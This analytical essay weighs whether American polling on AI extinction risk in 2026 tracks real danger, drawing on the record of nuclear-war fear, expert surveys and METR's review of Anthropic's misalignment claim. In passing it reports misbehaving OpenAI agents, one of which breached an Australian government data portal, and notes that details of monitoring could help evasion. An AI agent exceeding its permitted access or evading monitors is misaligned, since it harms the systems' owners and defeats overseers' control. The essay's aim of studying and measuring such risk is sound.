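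The economist Joel Slemrod used the Doomsday Clock to test whether Americans save less when they fear nuclear war. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) added measures of the perceived threat, including the Clock's setting, to a standard equation for American saving. A result from national totals alone would be fragile, because the Clock had moved only eleven times by 1984 and many other things affect saving.

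*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, by Slemrod and Bruce Russett, provides better evidence for the link because it uses 1990 surveys to compare individuals. Slemrod and Russett considered their results broadly consistent with the evidence from comparisons over time and across countries.

People could have been sincere with pollsters without being precise. A 50% chance of a world war in each decade implies a 75% chance of one within twenty years. Someone who believed that, and expected the war to wipe out their savings, would have little reason to save for retirement. At 1% a year, the chance over twenty years is 18%, which is a reason to save somewhat less but not to stop. Most Americans who gave high odds either used the numbers loosely or expected their savings to survive.

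### Did fear reduce the danger?

All these scores treat danger as independent of fear. If fear makes governments more careful, a public that is afraid at exactly the right times can look as if it panicked over nothing. Suppose that without public fear, the chance of nuclear war would be 2% in a tense year and 0.5% in a calm one, and that fear cuts the chance in tense years by three quarters. The chance would then be 0.5% every year, and historians would find no link between fear and danger, even though the fear was justified and useful.

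In *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, a three-volume history completed in 2003, the historian Lawrence Wittner made the fullest case that governments limited their nuclear weapons and held back from using them largely because protesters and a worried public pressed them to. The 1963 test ban fits his argument well, though it did more to reduce fallout than to reduce the risk of war.

The 1980s are harder to judge. Rühle (2022), in *Nuclear Fears*, points out that Western governments deployed their missiles despite the protests, that the peace movement then disappeared, and that the Soviet Union collapsed because of its own problems. Wittner would reply that protest pushed Reagan in 1981 to offer to cancel the missiles if Moscow scrapped its own, and that the 1987 treaty adopted much the same bargain. Protest may well have influenced the offer, but Moscow accepted it only under a new leader,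 and if McFarlane was right, Reagan had planned to negotiate all along.

Rühle, who worked for NATO, accepts that fear of nuclear war restrains governments. But he objects to letting that fear decide everything, because a country that gives way to every nuclear threat invites more of them. If fear of Russia's threats had led Western governments to abandon Ukraine in 2022, the immediate danger might have fallen, but other governments would have learned that nuclear threats work.

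Some restraint came from officials' fears rather than the public's. After China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, some of President Johnson's advisers wanted to attack its nuclear programme. Johnson asked a committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, the former Pentagon official who had revealed the American lead during the Berlin crisis, what to do. Gavin writes that the committee recommended almost everything short of preventive attack to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and he credits Johnson's support for this with laying the groundwork for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Public attention to nuclear war was falling sharply at the time.

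Leaders may also learn caution from close calls that the public never hears about. *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos's study of the 1983 war scare, found that such experiences can make decision-makers more careful. Reagan's diary after Able Archer is consistent with this, although historians disagree about how much the scare changed his policy.

Fear can also make war more likely. In September 1962, under pressure from Congress and the press over the Soviet build-up in Cuba, Kennedy publicly warned Moscow not to put offensive missiles there. The warning made it hard for him to do nothing when the missiles turned up. Hellman quotes him as regretting it: "Last month I should have said we don't care." Polls showed that few Americans wanted an invasion, so the pressure came more from politicians and magazines than from the general public. Too little fear is also a problem, and Pelopidas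 argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a source of danger.

Public fear had much less chance to help during false alarms. Arms Control Wonk (2019) argues that deterrence, diplomacy and arms control cannot explain why Arkhipov and Petrov acted as they did, and credits a sense of common humanity. Petrov himself gave a more practical reason, that the alarm showed too few missiles for a real attack. He had only minutes to decide, and the public did not know about the alarm.

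## Public concern about AI and what is known of the risk

In September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The total of 73% is slightly higher than the 69% who told YouGov in March 2022 that they were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war. But the AI question asks only whether AI "could potentially" be a threat, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly say they are somewhat concerned.

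Stronger wording produces lower figures. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In June 2025, 43% were concerned, including 16% who were very concerned. "Concerned" is still ambiguous, since people can use it to mean that extinction is likely or only that it would be terrible. YouGov once tested the question by first asking people how likely they thought this outcome was, and found much the same level of concern.

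Another YouGov result suggests that people don't answer such questions very literally. In a survey from early 2026, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, about the same share as for AI alone. The share should have been clearly higher, because nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are technologies too. People probably responded to whatever the question brought to mind.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys of general attitudes to AI and found more negative than positive views in each. The size of the gap depends on the answers offered. In June 2026, 52% told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In a CNN poll that September, three quarters were more fearful than hopeful, according to The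 Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026).

Many people also want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. This reflects more than fear of catastrophe. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

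### Likely extinction, low priority

Concern about AI has not made it a leading political issue. In October 2026, the economy, healthcare and a war with Iran were voters' top priorities, according to Saad (2026), *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years and that the share naming it had just reached a new high. In a spring survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues.

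The best evidence comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In the survey, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't list AI.

These figures imply that about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and gave AI priority. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Allowing for rounding, people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

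One explanation is that many of the 27% did not seriously mean "likely". Another is that they thought voting would make no difference, as Fiske argued people did about nuclear war in the 1980s. They may also have thought extinction was decades away, while expenses such as groceries were immediate.

### Protest, stories and votes

On 5 October 2026, five days after Quinnipiac published its 73% figure, a small group held signs outside New York's City Hall before a hearing on AI safety. An Associated Press photograph of the group accompanied Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. No protest against AI has been nearly as large as the 1982 nuclear freeze march in New York.

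Books and films are harder to interpret, because the popularity of works about dangerous AI is a poor guide to how dangerous people think real AI systems are. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller in 2025 with the argument that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. The same year, an AI tried to seize the world's nuclear arsenals in the film *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*. But audiences had already watched a machine start a nuclear war in *The Terminator* in 1984, when no computer could do anything of the kind.

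People have acted in much larger numbers against data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. In Jones (2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, seven in ten Americans opposed having one built nearby, including 48% who were strongly opposed. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The news outlet Capital B reported that opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

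Like the protests against fallout in the 1950s, these votes are a poor measure of how much people fear the larger danger. A voter could oppose a data center without thinking about human extinction. In the congressional elections on the same day, AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races, according to an analysis by the publication Transformer.

### Trends since 2022

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* has the longest useful series. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed within two points of that figure since. Pew also asked in 2021, but described AI differently.

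Other pollsters found more change after 2023. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 43% were concerned about human extinction, slightly below the 46% in an earlier poll of 20,810 adults. MarketingProfs reports that the share was 36% a year later, but 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes an 11-point rise within a year on Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University (2026) found that attitudes had improved for two years before worsening in 2026. Semafor gives the figures for the last two of those surveys.

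| Question | Asked by | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
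| AI does more harm than good | Bentley University and Gallup | 31% (2025), nearly 40% (2026) |

These series are compatible with a jump in concern in early 2023, a lull in 2024 and a new rise from 2025, but they do not show a steady rise since 2022. The new rise may not appear in Pew's results because so many people choose the middle answer to its question. In Quinnipiac's two 2026 polls, expectations of harm in daily life were no higher in September than in March, even though several warnings about rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) came shortly before the September poll.

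The recent change is partly political. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The split seems fairly new, since an October 2025 survey described in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue.

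Liberals and conservatives face the same danger from AI, so new evidence about it should have changed concern in both groups unless they heard different news. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown while President Trump opposed one because he feared losing ground to China. Some liberals may have become more worried partly because Trump was not. The company leaders know more about their systems than the public does, but they have commercial interests, so their warnings are not a neutral measure of the risk either.

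### Other countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans thought AI's current effect on society was negative and 10% thought it was positive, though most called it mixed.

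*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that fear of AI tended to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use it every day. Using AI doesn't seem to cause the fear. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27% expected a negative one. People in wealthy countries may worry more because they have more office jobs to lose, or because their newspapers cover AI more critically.

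A dangerous AI system could affect every country, so these differences cannot simply reflect differences in the global risk. Britain and France reacted just as differently to the Cuban missile crisis. British opinion on AI has also moved with the news. After prominent warnings in 2023, the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose ten points, according to YouGov (2023), which had been tracking opinion for six years.

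### Expert estimates of the risk

The worst outcomes people fear from AI would come from systems more capable than today's, so researchers have a much smaller record to study than they do for nuclear war. Most numerical estimates of the risk are therefore expert opinions.

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within a hundred years. The mean was about 14%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

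Researchers' answers also depended on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment from any future advance in AI, with no time limit, the median estimate was 5%. When they asked another group about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried about the subject or interested in it.

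The Forecasting Research Institute found lower estimates in a 2022 tournament. AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The two groups had months to exchange arguments, but their medians still differed by a factor of about eight.

Superforecasters earned their reputations by predicting events no more than a few years ahead, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to extinction by 2100. AI experts know the technology better, but people who think AI is dangerous may be more likely to study its risks. Both surveys also predate much of the recent progress in AI, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say in late 2026.

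### The METR review

Examining existing AI systems is a more direct way to judge the risk. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review of a claim by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or the training meant to align them. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

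The reason matters for how long the reassurance lasts. Suppose, only for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a company's models would attempt something catastrophic, and a 0.1% chance that such an attempt would succeed. The risk is then

10% × 0.1% = 0.01%

If more capable models raise the chance of success to 10%, the risk rises a hundredfold to 1%, even though the models are no more likely to make the attempt. If the risk were low because the models were reliably aligned, it could stay low despite such an increase in ability.

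The review also leaves out much of what people fear, because it covers only one company and one kind of danger. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A perfectly aligned model that did whatever its user asked could still help someone cause a disaster.

### What companies disclose

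By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of those within about five months. In one case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal in June, and the government learned of it only in September, the magazine Information Age reported.

These delays are short compared with the decades for which some nuclear incidents stayed secret, but that comparison is biased in AI's favor. Capable agents have existed for only a few years, so no secret about them can be very old yet. A list of known nuclear incidents made in late 1962 would also have shown mostly short delays, because the incident on the submarine B-59 was still secret and would have been left out. The 19 cases are those OpenAI detected and chose to publish, and the number that occurred may be quite different.

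A company that looks harder for misbehaviour by its AI models and reports it promptly will appear more dangerous than one that does neither. The number of reported incidents could therefore rise because models are behaving worse, because people are using them more, or because companies are monitoring them better.

METR's review contains direct evidence that the public record can be too reassuring. Anthropic showed METR some examples that were left out of the public version, and METR then thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may be good reasons to withhold such details, since they could help someone evade the monitoring. But people outside Anthropic and METR cannot judge how much the examples should change their minds.

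### Faster progress than expected

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

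Todd scored forecasts of things like revenue and test results, which don't measure danger, so people who underestimated progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk to the same degree. A model that is better at mathematics may also be better at finding flaws in other models, and a company with more revenue can spend more on safety or on building riskier systems.

A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on at least two estimates, the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives and the chance that it then causes a disaster. A superforecaster who put the first at 20% and the second at 2% would get a total of 0.4%. If they raised the first to 90% because of recent progress, the total would be 1.8%. This is more than four times as high but still below the 3% that AI experts gave in 2022, because most of the remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do.

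Progress bears more clearly on METR's judgement. If the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited, and abilities are growing faster than most people expected, that reason for reassurance will also stop applying sooner than they expected.

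## What the nuclear record implies for reading AI polls

Someone who reads that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI threatening human survival might conclude that the danger is probably high, because public concern tends to be high when danger is high.

The nuclear record supports only a weaker version of this argument. Americans' expectation of war mostly rose and fell with the danger, but neither the polls nor the declassified files show how large the danger was at any given time. A rise in concern about AI is therefore some evidence that the danger has grown, but not that it is large.

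Levels of concern can mislead when polls ask about different lengths of time. Pew Research Center's *World War III and Nuclear Terrorism* (2010) found that 58% of Americans expected a world war by 2050, and 53% expected terrorists to attack the country with a nuclear weapon. That was the year the United States and Russia signed New START. At the end of 1983, a much more dangerous time, 52% gave a world war at least even odds within ten years. The 2010 figure for world war is slightly higher, but it covers forty years instead of ten. Even odds over ten years imply a yearly danger about four times as high as even odds over forty.

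### A worked example

How much should a rise in concern change someone's mind? Suppose, only for illustration, that concern rises in 70% of periods when danger rises and in 40% of periods when it does not. A rise in concern is then 70/40, or 1.75, times as likely if danger is rising. Someone who is 20% confident that the danger from AI is rising has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. After learning that concern has risen, they should multiply those odds by 1.75 and convert the result back into a probability:

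0.25 × 1.75 = 0.44

0.44 / (1 + 0.44) = 30%

Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the danger was rising would move to about 30% after seeing the poll, so they should still think it is probably not rising. Someone who started at 80%, perhaps because AI models were becoming more capable, would move to 88%.

The nuclear record looks better than these invented numbers. Expectation of war moved in the same direction as danger in seven of the eight periods, rising in four and falling in three. The other period, 1992 to 2021, is too unclear to count.

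But seven periods is a very small sample. By the usual 95% standard, four rises out of four are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%, and no rises out of three with a true rate as high as 71%. If both rates were at those extremes, a rise in concern would be evidence that danger was not rising. That is unlikely, but these data can't rule it out.

The answer also depends on who is right about the near misses. If Tertrais is right, concern rose in the early 1980s without a rise in danger. The table shows how a starting belief of 20% would change under different readings of the record. All the rates are illustrative.

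| Reading of the nuclear record | Concern rises when danger rises | Concern rises when it does not | Ratio | 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many real near misses, alarm mostly justified | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 40% |
| Middle position | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 30% |
| Early 1980s alarm mostly a mistake | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Danger always low, so fear had little to track | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |

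Even the middle row overstates how much a poll tells someone who follows the news. In September 1961, a newspaper reader who knew about the Berlin Wall and the new Soviet nuclear tests learned almost nothing more about the danger from hearing that 53% of Americans expected a world war, because those Americans had read the same newspapers. A poll adds evidence about danger only if the respondents know something the reader does not.

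### Visible events and hidden faults

Large rises in fear of nuclear war followed events that people could read about, such as the fighting in Korea or the shooting down of the Korean airliner. Publicity was not always enough to raise fear. The false alarm at Thule was on national television, but there is no sign that it made Americans expect a war.

The same seems to be true of AI. In September 2026 the news was full of warnings from people inside the leading companies. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces them to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's alignment research, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Yet respondents to Quinnipiac's poll that month were no more likely than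 before to expect AI to do harm in daily life, though a question about extinction might have shown a change that this one missed.

A smaller study measured the effect of warnings more directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that 89 people estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after a public event at Harvard.

The paper, published in 2026, found an average rise of six percentage points. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The danger from AI was the same before and after the event, so the rise shows only that the speakers were persuasive. They may have been persuasive because they were right, but a pollster who found a similar rise across a whole country could not tell whether that was the reason.

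Warning people about extinction doesn't necessarily make it their main concern. In a University of Zurich experiment described by WordDisk, some people read about existential threats from AI, while others read about its present harms or benefits. Reading about existential threats made people more afraid of them, but people still worried more about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

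Public concern cannot respond to faults the public doesn't know about. Polls in 1983 could not have reflected Petrov's false alarm, and polls in 2026 could not reflect the examples that Anthropic showed METR but left out of its public report. If concern about AI rose or fell next year, the change would therefore tell us little about hidden faults.

A slow disaster might also go largely unnoticed. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war because AI's harms may spread unpredictably through connected systems. If that is right, there may be no single event like the Berlin crisis to raise public concern at the right time.

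### After a survived scare

Americans relaxed quickly after the Cuban crisis. Smith reports that the share naming Cuba as the country's most important problem fell from 31% in November 1962 to 3% by September 1963.

Research on near misses helps explain why people relax after a scare. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers tend to count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when chance prevented a failure. Later work by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger next time and take more risks.

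People don't always react this way. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many South Carolina residents evacuated for Bertha, which missed the state, but the false alarm had little effect on their decisions to evacuate for Fran. Dillon finds that people take more precautions if they think of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened.

Americans in 1963 had little reason to see the Cuban crisis that way. Secrecy hid some of the danger and made the crisis look like proof that the country could manage the next one.

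An AI company that catches a misbehaving model could likewise report that its safeguards worked or that only one safeguard prevented serious harm, and both statements could be true. Whether people should feel safer depends on what failed and whether anyone has fixed it.

### Is concern about AI a better signal?

Hardly anyone who answered Gallup's questions had seen a nuclear weapon, but many people use AI every day. They can notice when it makes mistakes, ignores instructions or becomes more capable, so their opinions about current systems, at least, should be better informed. Everyday use is less helpful for judging catastrophic risk. If METR is right that Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because their abilities were limited, years of harmless use are weak evidence about more capable models.

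The public also hears from insiders much sooner. Petrov's alarm stayed secret for ten years, whereas Coxon and Hubinger published their warnings immediately. But the news covers people who are worried enough to resign, not their contented colleagues. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey of more than 5,000 members of the American public and more than 1,000 AI researchers. The researchers were much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medical care, the economy and education. They could still see some chance of catastrophe, but the public is clearly not just repeating the typical expert's view.

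Concern about AI is also a worse signal of danger than fear of nuclear war was, partly because it includes many worries unrelated to catastrophe. In a British poll reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, 57% thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment. A photograph in Gardels's *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026) shows a march in London against the spread of data centers and the environmental and social effects of AI. The marchers also wanted a pause in development until new laws were in place.

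Averages can also hide groups that think about AI quite differently, as *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) points out. A country where everyone is slightly worried can have the same average as one where half the people are terrified and half are calm. The national figure for concern about extinction likewise hides the growing split between American liberals and conservatives.

Companies may also keep secrets longer than governments did. Many nuclear secrets came out because governments declassified their records, sometimes after years of requests from historians. AI companies generally have no duty to open their archives, and a company that goes out of business may not leave one.

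People who feared nuclear war could picture Hiroshima, but no AI disaster on that scale has happened. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. If so, public concern about AI could stay too low even as the danger grew.

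Fiction might have the opposite effect. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that public fear comes from culture rather than from a rational assessment of the danger. Stories about machines turning on people are much older than modern AI. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers wipe out humanity. Such stories may help explain why concern is high, but they can't easily explain why it jumped in 2023.

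### Arguments over the comparison

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear weapons because both could cause harm on a global scale. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this work, finds that many of these researchers use the nuclear case as a warning about what not to do. It also cites a basic objection from Zaidi and Dafoe that there is only one nuclear history to learn from and its surviving records may be biased. Even a rule that fits the nuclear case perfectly might still fail in another case.

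The political scientist John Mueller thinks people have exaggerated the dangers of both nuclear war and AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) recalls that in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving towards a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. In 1982 the bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* warned that humanity would soon have to choose between abolishing nuclear weapons and destroying itself. Neither prediction came true, and the Cold War ended peacefully.

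These examples are good evidence against Morgenthau's certainty, but not against more modest warnings, since the long peace is compatible with a danger of 1% a year. Mueller also chose predictions that failed. One was that the next war after the First World War would wipe out European civilisation. This was too pessimistic, but the Second World War did devastate the continent.

Mueller makes a stronger point about warnings such as Hubinger's. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% can claim to have been "90 percent right" if everyone survives. Survival would indeed be weak evidence against the 10% estimate. Someone who began by thinking that 10% and 0.1% were equally likely to be the correct figure should, after ten safe years, still give the higher one a 47% chance of being right. But sceptics' estimates are just as hard to refute, so both sides need evidence that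 is available before a disaster.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James A. Lewis distinguishes fear of nuclear war from fear of AI. He thinks nuclear war was a real existential threat, and that films about it taught people to expect catastrophe from other technologies, including AI. As evidence he lists failed predictions of famine, overpopulation and a pandemic that would kill tens of millions. The pandemic is an odd choice, because someone warned of one in 2019 and Covid-19 then killed seven million people by Lewis's own count. The list also shows at most that predictions of disaster often fail, which doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

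An essay published by AI and Faith, a group that discusses the ethics of AI, rejects the comparison because we know exactly how nuclear weapons could destroy us but not how AI could. This matters for reading polls because people who disagreed about nuclear war mostly disagreed about how likely it was, while people who disagree about AI also disagree about how a disaster would happen. Two people who say they are "very concerned" about AI may therefore be thinking of different events.

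That uncertainty does not make AI safe. One speaker quoted in *Why They Disagree* argues that AI is not like nuclear weapons, so fatalism about it is unwarranted and measured optimism is justified. Rejecting fatalism on that ground is reasonable, but the optimism does not follow, because if the comparison fails, the long nuclear peace is no reason for optimism about AI either.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison is partly misleading but helps show how much can depend on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can release models that others might use to cause great harm. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. People don't need technical knowledge to object to such an arrangement, so this concern may be better founded than their estimates of the odds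 of catastrophe.

### Better indicators than polls

Nuclear power regulators set safety requirements without waiting for public alarm or a disaster. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), designers of American reactors must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can support such an estimate by studying how often individual parts fail. They can also check it against the operating record. With about 400 reactors running worldwide, a rate of once in 10,000 years per reactor would mean one damaged core about every 25 years, so a serious underestimate would eventually show up in the record.

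Nobody can yet produce a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe, because researchers do not know all the ways one could begin. But companies could report smaller failures in a form that outsiders can interpret, including the number of tasks checked as well as the number of failures found. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks in one year, and the company checks 10% of them and finds ten serious failures. The next year the agents carry out ten million tasks, and the company checks half and finds 50. The number of reported failures has increased fivefold, but the rate has fallen from one in 10,000 checked tasks to one in 100,000.

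These numbers are invented, and they assume that the company chose the tasks it checked at random and was equally good at spotting failures in both years. A useful report would therefore give the number of tasks the agents performed, the number the company checked and how it chose them. It would also describe how far each failure got before something stopped it. Such records can exist without the public seeing them. American command centres counted their conference calls about missile signals in 1979 and 1980 and knew how many involved a possible threat. People would have learned more about the danger from those counts than from any Gallup poll.

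Outside audits can help reveal what companies leave out. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) recommends them along with incident reporting and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Auditors need access to material that the public cannot see, as METR had at Anthropic. They should ask both whether a risk is low and why. If they find that a model is safe only because it lacks some ability, they can name that ability so that others can test each new model for it.

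An audit can still miss things. Auditors may depend on the company for access or money, and their findings can go out of date when models change every few months. Polls are still useful for finding out what people want governments to do about AI. They would measure changes in concern better if pollsters repeated the same question, specified a time frame, and asked about extinction, misuse and jobs separately.
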